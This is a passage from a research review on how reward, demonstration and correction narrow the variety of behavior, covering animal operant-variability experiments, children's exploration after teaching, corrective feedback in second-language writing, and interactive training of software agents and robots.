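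The critics also question what the yoked control rules out. Under a lag schedule, a repeated sequence always goes unrewarded, so the animal must use at least two sequences to keep earning food. Under the yoked schedule, a bird can repeat one sequence all day and still get food occasionally. Nergaard and Holth therefore accept the yoked schedule as a control for occasional and delayed reward, but not for extinction of whatever the animal has just been doing. This objection seems correct, because although the yoked control shows that the timing of rewards can't explain the variety, both accounts predict the result.

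Another objection concerns measurement. Barba, in *Operant Variability*, also from 2012, argues that to show that reward acts on a property, researchers must reward that property and then show that it has changed. For example, rewarding forceful lever presses should produce more of them. In lag experiments, food depends on whether a sequence differs from the last few, but researchers usually report the U-value for a whole session. That value can be very low even when a bird always meets the requirement, as when it alternates between two sequences under lag 1. Researchers can fix this fairly easily by also reporting the share of trials that met the requirement, and several have.

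### Pauses, delays and approaching food

Nergaard and Holth collect several findings that count against the idea that variability is like force or speed, because in them variability responds differently to experimental conditions.

Forced pauses between responses can help animals vary, even though responses made long before a reward are normally harder to train. Morris (1987) required pigeons to produce four-peck sequences that differed from the last two. Fewer than 32 percent of sequences met this requirement when the birds could peck freely, compared with about 75 percent when a two-second pause followed each peck. Neuringer (1991) then compared rats that had to vary their sequences with rats that had to repeat the sequence LLRR. Pauses of up to six seconds had little effect on the repeating rats, but longer ones sharply reduced their success. The varying rats did better as the pauses lengthened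 to six seconds, and longer pauses did not reduce their success.

Page and Neuringer found that pigeons under lag 3 earned more food when each trial required eight pecks than when it required four, even though longer sequences are normally harder to learn. Odum and colleagues (2006) found that delaying the food disrupted a repeated sequence but hardly affected varied ones, although delays usually weaken control by reward. Alcohol also disrupts learned repetition and leaves learned variation largely intact.

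Neuringer and Jensen reply that a random generator would produce most of this pattern. An animal that chooses each response as if by tossing a coin has no need to remember earlier ones, so pauses and alcohol do it little harm. The effect of length follows from simple probability. Under lag 3, a coin-tossing bird succeeds unless it happens to match one of its last three sequences:

- with four pecks, (15/16)³, or about 82 percent of the time
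- with six pecks, (63/64)³, or about 95 percent
- with eight pecks, (255/256)³, or about 99 percent

They offer several possible explanations for the benefit of pauses. Memory of earlier responses might interfere with random choice. Animals that respond quickly also tend to hit the same key or lever twice, which a pause prevents. Slow responding might also increase variety regardless of what the schedule requires.

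The critics can also explain these findings. Nergaard and Holth suggest that longer sequences are harder to repeat and so disappear faster when they stop earning food, and that pauses keep the pecks from joining into a repeatable unit. The findings therefore count against the claim that variability behaves just like force or speed, but they don't show which mechanism produces variability.

Cherot, Jones and Neuringer (1996) required rats to complete four successful sequences for each food pellet. Some rats had to vary their sequences and others had to repeat them. Both groups became more repetitive as they got closer to earning the pellet, which made the repeating rats more accurate and the varying rats less accurate. Variety therefore weakened near the reward, unlike the rewarded property of most trained behavior, which becomes stronger.

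Neuringer and Jensen's answer is that food strengthens whatever behavior it depends on, while the expectation of food makes behavior more repetitive. They compare the conflict to training a hungry pigeon to stand still, which is very difficult because food excites the bird. The varying rats were still far more variable overall than the repeating ones, but this explanation implies that even a reward for variety may reduce variety when the learner is close to getting the reward.

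### Where the two accounts differ

Control by signals seems harder for the critics to explain than the yoked control. When a signal for varying comes on, the animal changes its behavior before any repetition has gone unrewarded under that signal. Even if the signal controls something simple, as a critic could reply, such as how often the animal switches levers, the animal has at least learned a general way of varying that it can start and stop, which leaves much less to disagree with Neuringer about.

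The accounts also seem to differ on whether rewarded variety carries over to new situations. Holth warns that talk of rewarded variability is misleading if it suggests that the variety extends beyond the particular responses that earned rewards. In a relevant experiment, Arnesen (2000) gave rats ten sessions, each with a new object such as a soup can, and rewarded them with food for touching, pushing or climbing on it in varied ways. Other rats met the same objects but got food regardless of what they did, and a third group was only handled. Each rat then had 20 minutes in an unfamiliar room with 30 new objects, each hiding a food pellet. The rats trained to vary found more pellets than either of the other groups.

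This looks like a general habit of trying things, but many of the other rats also froze or kept to the walls. The training may have made the first group bolder around strange objects more than it made them inventive. Only an increase in inventiveness would support the idea that reward acts on variety itself.

In *Effect of signaled reinforcement on response variability* (2023), Reed sounded a half-second tone when food arrived. Such tones generally help animals learn whatever a schedule rewards, so a tone should increase variety on a lag schedule if animals can learn to vary. If reward only strengthens the sequence that just earned it, one might expect the tone to produce more repetition.

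Sixteen rats worked under lag 8 with four-press sequences. Half had the tone first and half had it later. The tone raised the average U-value by about 15 percent. With another 16 rats on a threshold schedule, the tone raised it by about 8 percent. When another 32 rats could earn food without varying, the tone made them more repetitive. Partly in response to Nergaard and Holth's criticism of U-values, Reed also reported the share of sequences that met the variability requirement. That share changed in the same direction as the U-value.

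The individual results were less consistent. All eight rats that gained the tone partway through the lag experiment became more variable, but only four of the eight that lost it became clearly less variable. Reed raises the possibility that the tone also helped the rats remember which sequence had just been rewarded and avoid it. The results still fit Neuringer's view better than his critics', because the same tone had opposite effects depending on what the schedule rewarded.

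### Variety and hard-to-find responses

Whichever account is right, rewarding variety can help an animal find a response it would otherwise miss. Neuringer, Deiss and Olson (2000) tried to teach rats RLLRL, a sequence of five lever presses that rats find very difficult. One group earned food only for that sequence, and most of its members eventually stopped pressing. A second group also earned food for varying their sequences, up to about once a minute. A third group received the same extra food whatever they did. Only the rats rewarded for varying learned RLLRL, and the result was the same with a different target, LLRRL.

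The extra food kept the third group pressing, but it didn't depend on varying, so those rats seldom produced the target and rarely earned food for it. Rewarding variety kept the second group both pressing and varying, which extinction can't do for long.

Experiments with people have not replicated this result. Maes and van der Goot (2006) and Bizo and Doolan (2008) gave volunteers a similar task as a computer game, and only those rewarded solely for the target sequence learned it. Neuringer and Jensen have no firm explanation, but they note that the rats were hungry and worked for a hundred sessions or more, while the volunteers spent a short time at a computer. People may also start such a game by trying different things without being rewarded for it, in which case points for variety would mostly distract them from the target.

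## People and children taught one method that works

People who play a computer game for points may try different things at first, but they tend to repeat what works once they find it. Schwartz (1982), in *Reinforcement-Induced Behavioral Stereotypy*, gave 115 undergraduates much the same task he had given pigeons. They had to press each of two keys four times, in any of the 70 possible orders.

In the first of seven experiments, the students came to repeat particular sequences and gave up others that would have earned just as much, as Antonitis's rats did at their slot. When Schwartz stopped the rewards, the students' sequences became more varied. Kinloch and colleagues found only two earlier experiments of this kind with people and did not count this one. When Schwartz rewarded only some of the 70 sequences, the students still repeated themselves, but they chose their favorites from the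 smaller set.

Schwartz also made the reward depend on variety. The students met the requirement with what he calls "the least variation possible", much as pigeons under lag 1 can alternate between two sequences. People can probably remember longer cycles than pigeons, so a rule strict enough to make a pigeon unpredictable might only lead a person to repeat a longer cycle.

### Looking for the rule

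In other experiments, Schwartz asked students to work out the rule that determined which sequences earned a reward. Students asked to do this from the start did not become repetitive. But students who had first earned rewards for successful sequences were worse at finding rules.

Repeating one successful sequence is a poor way to find a rule. If a rule requires four presses of each key, starting with two left presses, then LLLLRRRR satisfies it, and so do 14 other sequences. A student who always presses LLLLRRRR is rewarded every time but can't tell whether the reward depends on starting with two lefts, ending with a right, or switching keys only once. Trying LLRRRRLL would rule out the last two possibilities. Trying LRLLLRRR would show that the start matters, because that sequence goes unrewarded. A student who is used to being right may be reluctant to try a sequence that could fail.

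That reluctance seems to persist even when people have no earnings to protect. In Schwartz's last experiment, earlier rewards interfered with the search for a rule whether or not the reward conditions still applied. He concluded that reward encourages people to repeat what has worked, until the whole sequence becomes a single unit of behavior.

Schwartz (1988), in *The Experimental Synthesis Of Behavior*, acknowledged that the early training in this design combined reward with a task that produces a lot of repetition, so either could have done the harm. He reported four more experiments, in which a history of reward for particular successful patterns hurt performance even on later tasks that were quite different. He also warned that if teaching by reward became widespread enough, intelligent variation might disappear from human behavior.

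### Students who solved just as many problems

Two years later, another team tested the claim and did not find the harm. Steele, Hayes and Brownstein (1990), in *Reinforcement, stereotypy, and rule discovery*, compared three groups of college students. In a training session, the first group earned rewards for pressing two keys in a particular sequence. The second group received rewards regardless of what they pressed. The third group had no training.

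All three groups then worked on a series of problems. Each problem required four presses of each key, plus something else that changed from problem to problem, and the students had to discover the rule. The groups solved the same number of problems and needed the same number of trials to solve them, so Steele and colleagues found no sign that a habit had stopped students from solving problems or slowed them down.

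During training, students whose rewards did not depend on their presses were as repetitive as students rewarded for success. This was unexpected, because the first group should have repeated itself less if reward for success makes people repetitive. Steele and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure to the task may be enough to make people repetitive. This seems plausible, since someone repeatedly pressing two keys with no reason to vary will probably settle into whatever pattern is easiest. Page and Neuringer's pigeons also became repetitive when food came regardless of what they pecked.

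The comparison doesn't entirely rule out reward as a cause, though. Students in the second group still received rewards, and each reward may have strengthened whatever they had just pressed. To separate the effects of reward and exposure, the experiment would need a group that pressed the keys for just as long but received no rewards. The untrained group can't serve as that comparison because it skipped the training session.

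Finding no difference is also weaker evidence than finding harm, because a small study or badly chosen problems can hide a real effect. But an effect that threatened intelligent variation in general should be easier to reproduce than this one has been.

### What survives of the claim

In training, Schwartz accepted any order of presses, while Steele and colleagues describe rewarding "a particular sequence". This difference doesn't explain the conflicting results well, because students held to one sequence should have formed a stronger habit than students who could choose among 70, and so should have had more trouble later.

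Both studies found that people become repetitive when they practice a task like this. Both also found, more or less, that people can stop when given a reason to. Schwartz's students did not become repetitive if he asked them to look for a rule, and Steele's trained students were as good at searching for rules as untrained students. The result on minimal variation also stands, since Steele and colleagues did not test it and it matches what animals do under undemanding lag schedules.

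The lasting harm is much less certain. Schwartz found it in several experiments, but another laboratory looked for it directly and did not find it, so it would be unwise to base a prediction about other learners on it.

There is also little support for the broader worry that working for rewards interferes with discovery in general. In *Can Cognitive Discovery Be Incentivized With Money?*, Osborn Popp, Newell and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments in which people had to discover the rule behind a set of categories. Money made no difference to how well they did. In a sixth experiment, where people only had to recognize the categories, money had a large effect on response times and a small one on performance, so the payments evidently could change behavior. None of these experiments tested what happens after long practice with one successful response, so they don't settle the disagreement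 between Schwartz and Steele.

### A toy with four functions

A single demonstration can narrow a young child's behavior before the child has received any reward. For *The double-edged sword of pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues built a toy from colored plastic pipes, with four functions that were not obvious from looking at it. Pulling a yellow tube out of a purple one made a squeak. A hidden button lit up the end of a blue tube, a small pad played music, and a black tube contained mirrors that showed children their own faces reversed.

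Eighty-five preschoolers, aged four to six, met the toy one at a time in a science museum. The experimenter introduced it in one of four ways:

- **Taught** (25 children). She said she would show the child how the toy worked, made it squeak, said "This is how my toy works!" and made it squeak again.
- **Interrupted** (20 children). She gave the same demonstration, then immediately said she had forgotten to write something down and had to go and do it.
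- **Accidental** (20 children). She said she had just found the toy, made it squeak as if by accident, acted surprised and did it again.
- **No demonstration** (20 children). She only looked at the toy with the child.

She then invited every child to play and "figure out how this toy works". The table shows the averages. The last column gives the number of the other three functions a child found.

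| Condition | Seconds of play | Different kinds of action | Kinds of action in the first minute | Share of play spent on the squeaker | Other functions found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taught | 119 | 4.00 | 3.16 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted | 180 | 5.30 | 3.75 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accidental | 133 | 5.90 | 4.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.15 | 4.15 | – | 1.15 |

The taught children did about 30 percent fewer kinds of things with the toy than the others did on average, and they found fewer of its functions. The light, the music and the mirrors were all good things to find, so this was a loss of acceptable diversity. The difference was already there in the first minute, so it didn't arise only because the taught children stopped playing sooner.

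The statistical tests compared the taught children with the other three groups combined, so they don't rule out differences among those three. The interrupted children fell between the taught and accidental groups on several measures. The interruption may have removed only part of the effect of teaching.

### The inference from what a teacher leaves out

Habit can't easily explain these results. The children had not touched the toy before they started to play, so they had no rewarded response to repeat. The taught and interrupted children also heard the same introduction and squeak, and differed only in whether the adult seemed to have finished.

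Bonawitz and colleagues propose that the children were reasoning about the teacher. A helpful adult who knows the toy would show everything worth knowing, so if she shows only the squeaker, there is probably nothing else to find. If she has to leave early or doesn't know how the toy works, showing only one function is very weak evidence that there are no others.

Their model has two parts. The learner considers how likely the teacher would be to give this demonstration under each hypothesis about the toy, and multiplies that by how plausible the hypothesis was to begin with. The teacher, in turn, tends to choose demonstrations that make the learner believe the true hypothesis:

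P(hypothesis | demonstration) ∝ P(teacher chooses demonstration | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

P(teacher chooses demonstration | hypothesis) ∝ P(hypothesis | demonstration)

Suppose a child thinks a toy is equally likely to have only a squeaker or both a squeaker and a light. If someone sets off the squeaker by accident, the chance that the toy has no light stays at 1/2, because the accident could happen with either toy.

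Now a teacher demonstrates only the squeaker. If the toy had no light, she could show nothing else. If it had a light, she could show the squeaker alone, leaving the child's belief in the light at 1/2, or show both, raising it to 1. She chooses in proportion to these numbers, so when there is a light she shows the squeaker alone one time in three. The chance that the toy has no light is therefore 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 3/4. If the teacher expects the child to reason this way, she has even more reason to show the light when there is one, so the chance that there is no light rises to 5/6. Another round of this reasoning raises it to 7/8.

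Bonawitz and colleagues also tested a prediction about overheard lessons with 64 more preschoolers. A teacher chooses a lesson to suit the person she is teaching, so a child who overhears it should draw the same conclusion as a child taught directly only if the person being taught knows about as much as the child who overhears. One group of children received the lesson themselves. A second group overheard the experimenter teach another child, a third overheard her teach their own parent, and a fourth heard her say to herself that she liked making the toy squeak.

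Children who received the lesson did 3.13 kinds of things with the toy on average, and those who overheard it given to another child did 3.94. Children who overheard it given to a parent did 5.31, and those who saw the adult amusing herself did 5.13. Bonawitz and colleagues admit that the children may simply have found another child more interesting to watch than a parent, but point out that they learned about the squeaker equally well in both cases.

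If children reason in this way, narrowing their exploration is sensible, and it hurts them only when the teacher leaves out something useful. A teacher who showed all four functions would have left the children with little to discover. Bonawitz and colleagues also suggest letting learners explore before teaching them, since even a well-informed teacher can't know everything a learner might find.

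This kind of narrowing comes from an inference about the teacher, which one remark can change, whereas a habit might take practice to undo. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit*, a review of research on human teaching, argues that teachers can reduce faithful copying by making their intentions clear. It cites a finding by Clegg and Legare that children copied unnecessary steps more faithfully when an adult presented those steps as the conventional way to do something.

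### Praise for a child's own discovery

Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, repeated parts of the experiment with 148 Hungarian preschoolers and a toy that also had four functions. They added comments from the experimenter, which are closer to feedback. Some children saw a demonstration, which the experimenter either completed or interrupted. Others played until they found a function for themselves, and the experimenter then took the toy away for a moment. She told half of these children "Super! This is how this toy can be played with!" and the other half only "Super." All of them then played alone. The remaining 20 children played without a demonstration or a comment.

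| What came before free play | Different kinds of action | Share of play spent on the first function | Other functions found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete demonstration | 4.44 | 52% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted demonstration | 6.16 | 29% | 1.34 |
| Own discovery, with "This is how..." | 5.75 | 53% | 1.09 |
| Own discovery, with "Super" only | 6.09 | 43% | 1.03 |

The original finding replicated for the range of actions, which was clearly lower after a complete demonstration than in the other three groups. Children also found fewer functions after a complete demonstration, but this difference narrowly missed the stricter significance threshold that Zsoldos and Király used because they were making two comparisons. Time spent playing did not differ between the groups, nor had it in the second American experiment. Teaching seems to affect what children do with a toy more reliably than how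 long they play with it.

Children who heard "This is how this toy can be played with!" after their own discovery later explored almost as widely as those who heard only "Super." Children who heard the same sentence after a demonstration played much more narrowly, so the wording alone can't explain the narrowing. Zsoldos and Király suggest that the comment after a discovery encouraged all the child's earlier exploring, as well as the action that worked.

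The inference from omission offers another explanation. An adult who demonstrates a function has chosen it from everything the toy can do, whereas one who comments on a child's discovery is responding to whatever the child happened to find. When the adult is only commenting, the child has little reason to infer from her silence about other functions that there are none.

These results call for some caution because the children who remained in the two discovery groups may have been keener explorers to begin with. Zsoldos and Király replaced ten children in those groups who were unwilling or unable to find a function, compared with five passive children in the two demonstration groups.

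### What silence means when a teacher corrects

The children who watched the adult demonstrate the squeaker had done nothing to correct, and "Super" is praise, so neither is an example of correction. But the same reasoning lets us predict how learners will respond to a teacher who corrects some acts and says nothing about others.

A learner who tries something and hears no objection can ask whether the teacher would have objected if it had been wrong. Let a be the chance that an act is acceptable before the learner hears anything, and c the chance that the teacher corrects an act that is wrong. If the teacher never corrects an acceptable act, then

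P(acceptable | silence) = a / (a + (1 − a)(1 − c))

If an act starts with a 50 percent chance of being acceptable (a = 0.5), silence from a teacher who catches 90 percent of errors raises that chance to 91 percent. If the teacher catches only half of the errors, silence raises it to 67 percent. A careful teacher's corrections should therefore make learners more confident that whatever the teacher doesn't correct is acceptable, and so help to preserve acceptable diversity.

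Praise can reverse this. If the same teacher, who catches half of the errors, also praises 90 percent of acceptable acts, the chance that an act is acceptable falls to 17 percent when the teacher stays silent. The learner would then have good reason to drop acts that the teacher didn't comment on, including some acceptable ones.

The learner also can't infer anything from a teacher's silence about acts the learner hasn't tried, since the teacher had no occasion to object to them. A demonstration, by contrast, counts against every act it leaves out. But a learner who dislikes being corrected may still stick to acts that have already passed without comment, even while believing that many others are acceptable.

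People draw conclusions about untried acts from rules stated in advance. In *MORAL LEARNING in the OPEN SOCIETY*, Gaus and Nichols report learning experiments in which people who learned prohibitions tended to infer that they were free to do anything else, while people who learned permissions tended to infer that anything else was forbidden. This would fit the idea that correction works like a prohibition and demonstration like a permission, but the experiments concern what people think a rule allows, which may differ from how widely they then vary their behavior.

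Many corrections both mark an error and demonstrate an answer, as when a teacher crosses out a pupil's sentence and writes a better one above it. The pupil may reasonably take the new sentence as the only good one, especially if the teacher seems expert and unhurried. If so, supplying an answer should reduce the variety of pupils' acceptable answers more than marking the error alone, and presenting the answer as one example among several should make the loss smaller.

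## Language learners whose writing errors are corrected

Written corrective feedback is a teacher's marking of language errors in a student's text. *Dynamic written corrective feedback frequency and its effects on ESL writing* (Hartshorn, Rice and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92 percent of more than 1,000 teachers of English as a second or foreign language said they corrected errors in their writing classes. Many researchers have compared corrected students with uncorrected ones, and some have checked whether the corrected students go on to write more simply.

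### Truscott's argument

In 1996 John Truscott argued that "grammar correction has no place in writing courses and should be abandoned". He thought it didn't work and had harmful side effects. One was avoidance, an argument he developed in 2004 and 2007. Students often misunderstand a correction, or understand it but can't yet apply it in a new text. The easiest way to escape the same correction next time is to stop using the construction. In *The Effect of Comprehensive Written Corrective Feedback*, Valizadeh (2022) describes the prediction that students will write simplified texts they feel sure of getting right.

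Avoidance would also make correction look more effective than it is. Suppose a student gets 90 percent of main clauses right but only half of subordinate clauses, such as "which had been growing". In a text with 12 main and 8 subordinate clauses, about 74 percent of the clauses will be correct. If the student then writes 18 main clauses and 2 subordinate ones, without having become more accurate at either, the figure rises to 86 percent.

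Corrected students might also simplify their writing without meaning to avoid anything. According to Skehan's trade-off hypothesis, attention is limited, so a writer who concentrates on accuracy has less to spare for complicated sentences. Robinson disagrees, arguing that a demanding task can improve both accuracy and complexity. If Skehan is right, simplification should affect the whole text and may fade as the rules become automatic. Truscott's account instead predicts that students will stop using the particular constructions their teachers corrected.

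### An experiment in Dutch schools

The largest of the experiments described here is by Van Beuningen, De Jong and Kuiken (2012), in *Evidence on the effectiveness of comprehensive error correction in second language writing*. They worked with 268 multilingual pupils in the second year of Dutch secondary school, most of them from Moroccan, Turkish or Surinamese families. After a short biology lesson, the pupils wrote about a biology topic in Dutch. A week later, the researchers divided each class at random into four groups:

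- **Direct correction.** The pupils saw the right form for every error and revised their texts.
- **Indirect correction.** The pupils saw a code marking each error and had to work out the right form themselves as they revised.
- **Self-editing.** The pupils revised their texts without any feedback.
- **Extra practice.** The pupils wrote a new text instead of revising the old one.

All the pupils wrote new texts one week and four weeks after this session, and both corrected groups made fewer errors in them than the uncorrected groups. Only direct correction improved grammar in the new texts, while indirect correction reduced other errors, such as poor word choice, the most.

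To test for avoidance, the researchers measured structural complexity as the percentage of clauses that were subordinate. They measured lexical diversity with Guiraud's index, the number of different words divided by the square root of the total number of words. The square root adjusts for longer texts repeating more words, so a 100-word text with 60 different words and a 400-word text with 120 both score 6.

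In *Effects of teacher, automated, and combined feedback on syntactic complexity*, Thi and Nikolov (2023) found no sign on either measure that correction had simplified the pupils' writing. If anything, the corrected pupils used more complex structures than those who had only practiced.

Direct correction did no harm, even though a single demonstration can lead children to ignore a toy's other functions. This may be because a teacher who changes "she go" to "she goes" leaves the rest of the sentence as the pupil wrote it and doesn't suggest that it is the only sentence worth writing. The marking also covered every error, so pupils could treat anything unmarked as safe to use again.

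However, the experiment was a mild test of Truscott's worry. The pupils received only one round of correction, and Van Beuningen, De Jong and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in a short summary, *The effectiveness of comprehensive corrective feedback in improving L2 written accuracy*, that researchers rather than the usual teachers ran the sessions. Pupils may be less afraid of making mistakes in front of a visitor. They also heard Dutch all day, so they had many chances to encounter the constructions they had got wrong. A student who uses English only in class may find it easier to stop using such constructions.

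### Studies that found simpler writing

Earlier experiments were too flawed to settle the question. Valizadeh reviews three of them. Robb, Ross and Shortreed (1986) gave Japanese students four kinds of correction, and complexity rose about equally under all four, but there was no uncorrected group for comparison. Sheppard (1992) found lower complexity with attention to individual errors than with comments on meaning, but the difference was not statistically significant, and this study also had no uncorrected group. Chandler (2003) reported no change but relied on overall ratings of the writing, which could easily miss a change in sentence structure.

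Thi and Nikolov list ten later studies, including the Dutch one. By their account, complexity rose in four, changed little or not at all in four, and fell in two. These counts suggest that correction doesn't usually simplify writing, but the studies differ too much in students, tasks and measures for the counts to show how large any effect is.

Both studies that found a fall used dynamic written corrective feedback, in which students write for about ten minutes in each class and the teacher marks every error with a code. The students then revise until no errors remain and keep a tally of the kinds of errors they make. This should encourage avoidance more than the Dutch experiment did, because students who get an ambitious sentence wrong have to do extra work. Schwartz's pigeons faced a similar problem, since they lost the trial if they pecked either key a fifth time.

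In one of the two, *Dynamic Written Corrective Feedback in First-Year Composition*, Eckstein and Bell (2021) compared the writing of 63 second-language students at the beginning and end of a university writing course. The 30 who received this kind of correction ended up writing significantly less complex sentences than the control group. But they also made significantly more verb errors, which doesn't fit Truscott's account very well, because students who simplify to stay safe should make fewer mistakes. Eckstein and Bell suggest instead that the method may have conflicted with other aims of the course, such as teaching students to write for a particular audience.

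### Whether avoidance explains the gains in accuracy

Hartshorn and colleagues used shorter versions of the method with 101 students in an intensive English program. One group wrote for five minutes four days a week, and another for ten minutes two days a week. A control group had ordinary grammar lessons. Before and after the 14-week course, every student wrote for 70 minutes on five topics.

The share of error-free clauses rose by 14 percentage points in the four-day group, 12 in the two-day group and 3 in the control group. The researchers measured complexity by the average length of a T-unit, which is a main clause with any subordinate clauses attached to it. The average T-unit became 0.85 words shorter in the two-day group and 0.73 words longer in the control group. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but the four-day group did not differ reliably from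 the control group.

The number of clauses per T-unit hardly changed, so avoiding subordinate clauses could explain little of the gain in accuracy. The two-day group went from 2.08 clauses per T-unit to about 2.00. Since each T-unit has exactly one main clause, the share of clauses that were subordinate fell from about 52 percent to 50 percent. Even if every subordinate clause had contained an error and no main clause had, this drop would account for only about 2 of the 12 points by which accuracy rose. The four-day group became more accurate while using slightly more subordinate clauses than before.

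These students therefore can't have improved mainly by giving up subordinate clauses. They may have avoided difficulties within clauses, such as long noun phrases, which would fit the shorter T-units. But the experiment can't show that correction caused the shortening, because the researchers compared existing classes and the control students did no short timed writing each week. The practice itself may have taught the corrected students to write shorter sentences.

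The corrected students didn't write less overall, either. The four-day group produced 413 more words on the final tests than on the first, while the control group produced 94 more. Weekly timed practice probably explains much of that difference too.

Valizadeh's own experiment found the opposite effect. Ninety Turkish university students, in three groups of 30, wrote an essay a week for five weeks. One group received the correct form for each grammatical error, and another received a grammatical explanation. The third received comments only on content, spelling and organization. On a later essay, the group given correct forms scored higher than the third group on three of ten complexity measures, including clauses per sentence. One of these advantages disappeared within two weeks. Explanations made no significant difference.

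This is the opposite of what we might expect if giving learners the answer narrows their range more than describing the error does. The correct forms may have shown students how to finish sentences they would otherwise have abandoned. But the groups were whole classes, so something else about the class that received correct forms could explain the result.

### Recent reviews and automated corrections

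Recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, are of limited help on the question of diversity. For example, *Effectiveness of written corrective feedback in developing L2 accuracy* (Brown, Liu and Norouzian, 2023) examined accuracy. *Every Advantage has its Disadvantage* (2025), an article on the side effects of teacher feedback, notes that reviews have concentrated on its benefits.

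Liu and Tang (2025), in *The effect of task repetition on L2 learners' writing performance*, combined 17 studies of students who repeated writing tasks without correction. Repetition improved the range and sophistication of vocabulary by 0.24 standard deviations but had very little effect on sentence complexity. An uncorrected comparison group is therefore important, because corrected students whose vocabulary stayed the same over a course might have ended up with a slightly weaker vocabulary than practice alone would have given them.

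Thi and Nikolov followed 27 students in Myanmar who received comments from a teacher on one essay, corrections from the program Grammarly on the next, and both on two more. The study had no uncorrected group. None of six complexity measures changed significantly over the semester, and the drafts students revised after Grammarly's corrections were about as complex as the originals. Thi and Nikolov also summarize two studies of the Chinese program Pigai. One found that some aspects of complexity improved, and the other found no change.

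Chatbot feedback may have too little lasting influence to cause much avoidance. *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (2026), a meta-analysis, found no significant effects from ChatGPT's feedback. It also found that students applied little of what they learned from automated feedback in general to new writing tasks.

All this evidence on automated feedback is about the quality or complexity of each student's writing. If a program suggests the same phrase to everyone in a class, their essays could become more alike even if each stays as complex as before. To detect this, researchers would have to compare students' texts with one another, as AI researchers compare a model's answers to the same question.

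### Complexity and variety

Complexity is a poor measure of variety, even within one student's writing. A student who replaces every "that" or "which" clause with a "because" clause uses fewer types of clause, but the percentage of subordinate clauses stays the same. A student who writes about the same safe idea every week can still use long sentences and a wide vocabulary.

The percentage of subordinate clauses can also fall when a student improves, because it includes clauses with errors. Suppose a student writes 8 subordinate clauses in a text of 20 clauses and gets 4 of them right. After correction, the student writes 5 in a text of the same length and gets them all right. The percentage falls from 40 to 25, even though the student wrote one more correct subordinate clause.

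Whether this counts as a loss depends on the purpose of the writing. In a job application, the 3 missing clauses would only have been mistakes. In a language class, failed attempts may be how a student learns, so a teacher might reasonably want more of them. Lee (2019), whom Hartshorn and colleagues quote, argues that students take more risks when a page has fewer marks, and may otherwise choose "grammatically safe expressions" that don't say what they mean. Comparing what students meant to say with what they wrote would test this claim more directly than counting clauses.

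The usual measures may also miss changes in writing. Bulté and Housen followed 45 adults through a short intensive English course and found that popular measures, including subordination ratios and lexical richness, did not necessarily capture how their writing developed. The last test in the Dutch experiment came four weeks after correction, a shorter period than the course, so the experiment could have missed some simplification. However, its measure of subordination was apparently sensitive enough to distinguish the corrected pupils from those who only practiced.

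### Weaker students

An average could also hide avoidance among the students with the most to fear from correction. If the weakest third of a class went from 30 percent subordinate clauses to 15 percent, while everyone else went from 40 percent to 47.5 percent, the class average would be 36.7 percent both times.

Thi and Nikolov's data give some reason to doubt that anything so drastic happened to their students. Subordinate clauses averaged 36 percent of all clauses both before and after the semester. A split like the one in the example would have roughly doubled the spread between students, but the standard deviation rose only from 8 to 9 percentage points. A smaller retreat by a few students could still have gone unnoticed.

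They also divided the students into high, middle and low performers based on their first test. All three groups used more subordinate clauses over the four revised essays, and the weakest students showed no sign of having switched to simple sentences. But the first two essays were arguments and the last two were stories, and the two genres call for different kinds of sentences. With only 27 students and no uncorrected group for comparison, the study can't rule out that correction makes weaker writers more cautious.

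## Software agents and robots corrected by human trainers

People who train software agents and robots often give feedback while the learner is still acting, by pressing one button for good and another for bad, whereas a language teacher usually marks an essay after the student has finished it. From 2009 onward, researchers tried several rules for turning those presses into changes in behavior. Nobody can inspect the rule by which a pigeon or a pupil learns, but designers write an agent's rule, so we can calculate how a correction affects the agent's other possible behaviors.

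### Predicting the trainer's approval

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which the agent learns to predict how much approval the trainer would give each action in each situation. After each signal, the agent moves its prediction partway toward the feedback it received. For example, if it predicted 0, received −1 and moves halfway, the new prediction is −0.5.

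Knox and Stone's agents always took the action with the highest prediction. They explored only when penalties lowered the prediction for a bad action below that for another action. This was enough for the tasks in the paper, but Knox and Stone point out that an agent needs another way to explore if there are actions the trainer doesn't know about or can't judge.

The rule can eliminate good alternatives that nobody has criticized. Suppose an agent has three possible actions, each with a prediction of 0. It tries the first, gets −1 and lowers its prediction for that action to −0.5. It then tries the second, gets +1 and raises that prediction to 0.5. The third action may be just as good, but the agent won't try it while the trainer stays satisfied. The behavior of Antonitis's rats narrowed gradually in much the same way, but a TAMER agent's behavior can narrow after a single reward.

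When the trainer gives no feedback, TAMER does not update the agent, because the trainer may have looked away or decided that the agent is already good enough. A TAMER agent whose trainer leaves therefore keeps choosing the action it rates highest indefinitely, whereas in extinction a learned behavior fades once reinforcement stops.

Weak praise can make a learner abandon a behavior that it would have kept with no feedback. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, used TAMER to teach a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. They gave many rapid rewards to teach it to stay. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed, and the trainer gave it one reward. It then moved forward. A reward smaller than the robot predicts lowers its prediction, even if the trainer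 means the reward as praise. If the robot had predicted 5 for staying and 3 for moving, a single reward of 1 could have lowered the first prediction to 2.6, below the second.

### Feedback relative to what the agent already does

TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same feedback regardless of what the agent did before. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers had programmed its moves in advance, and on the third run it always took a route that avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest.

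People rated the first step of that detour on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 among those who had twice watched the dog walk straight through the green squares, −18.3 among those who had already seen it take the detour, and −10.8 among those who had seen it take the shortest route. The last two groups did not differ reliably. People therefore praised the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and criticized it when it did not.

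Rising standards like these can make an agent abandon acceptable behaviors. The trainers had asked for speed, so it was fair to criticize the detour. But if several routes are good enough and the trainer keeps comparing each one with the best so far, the agent may eventually use only one.

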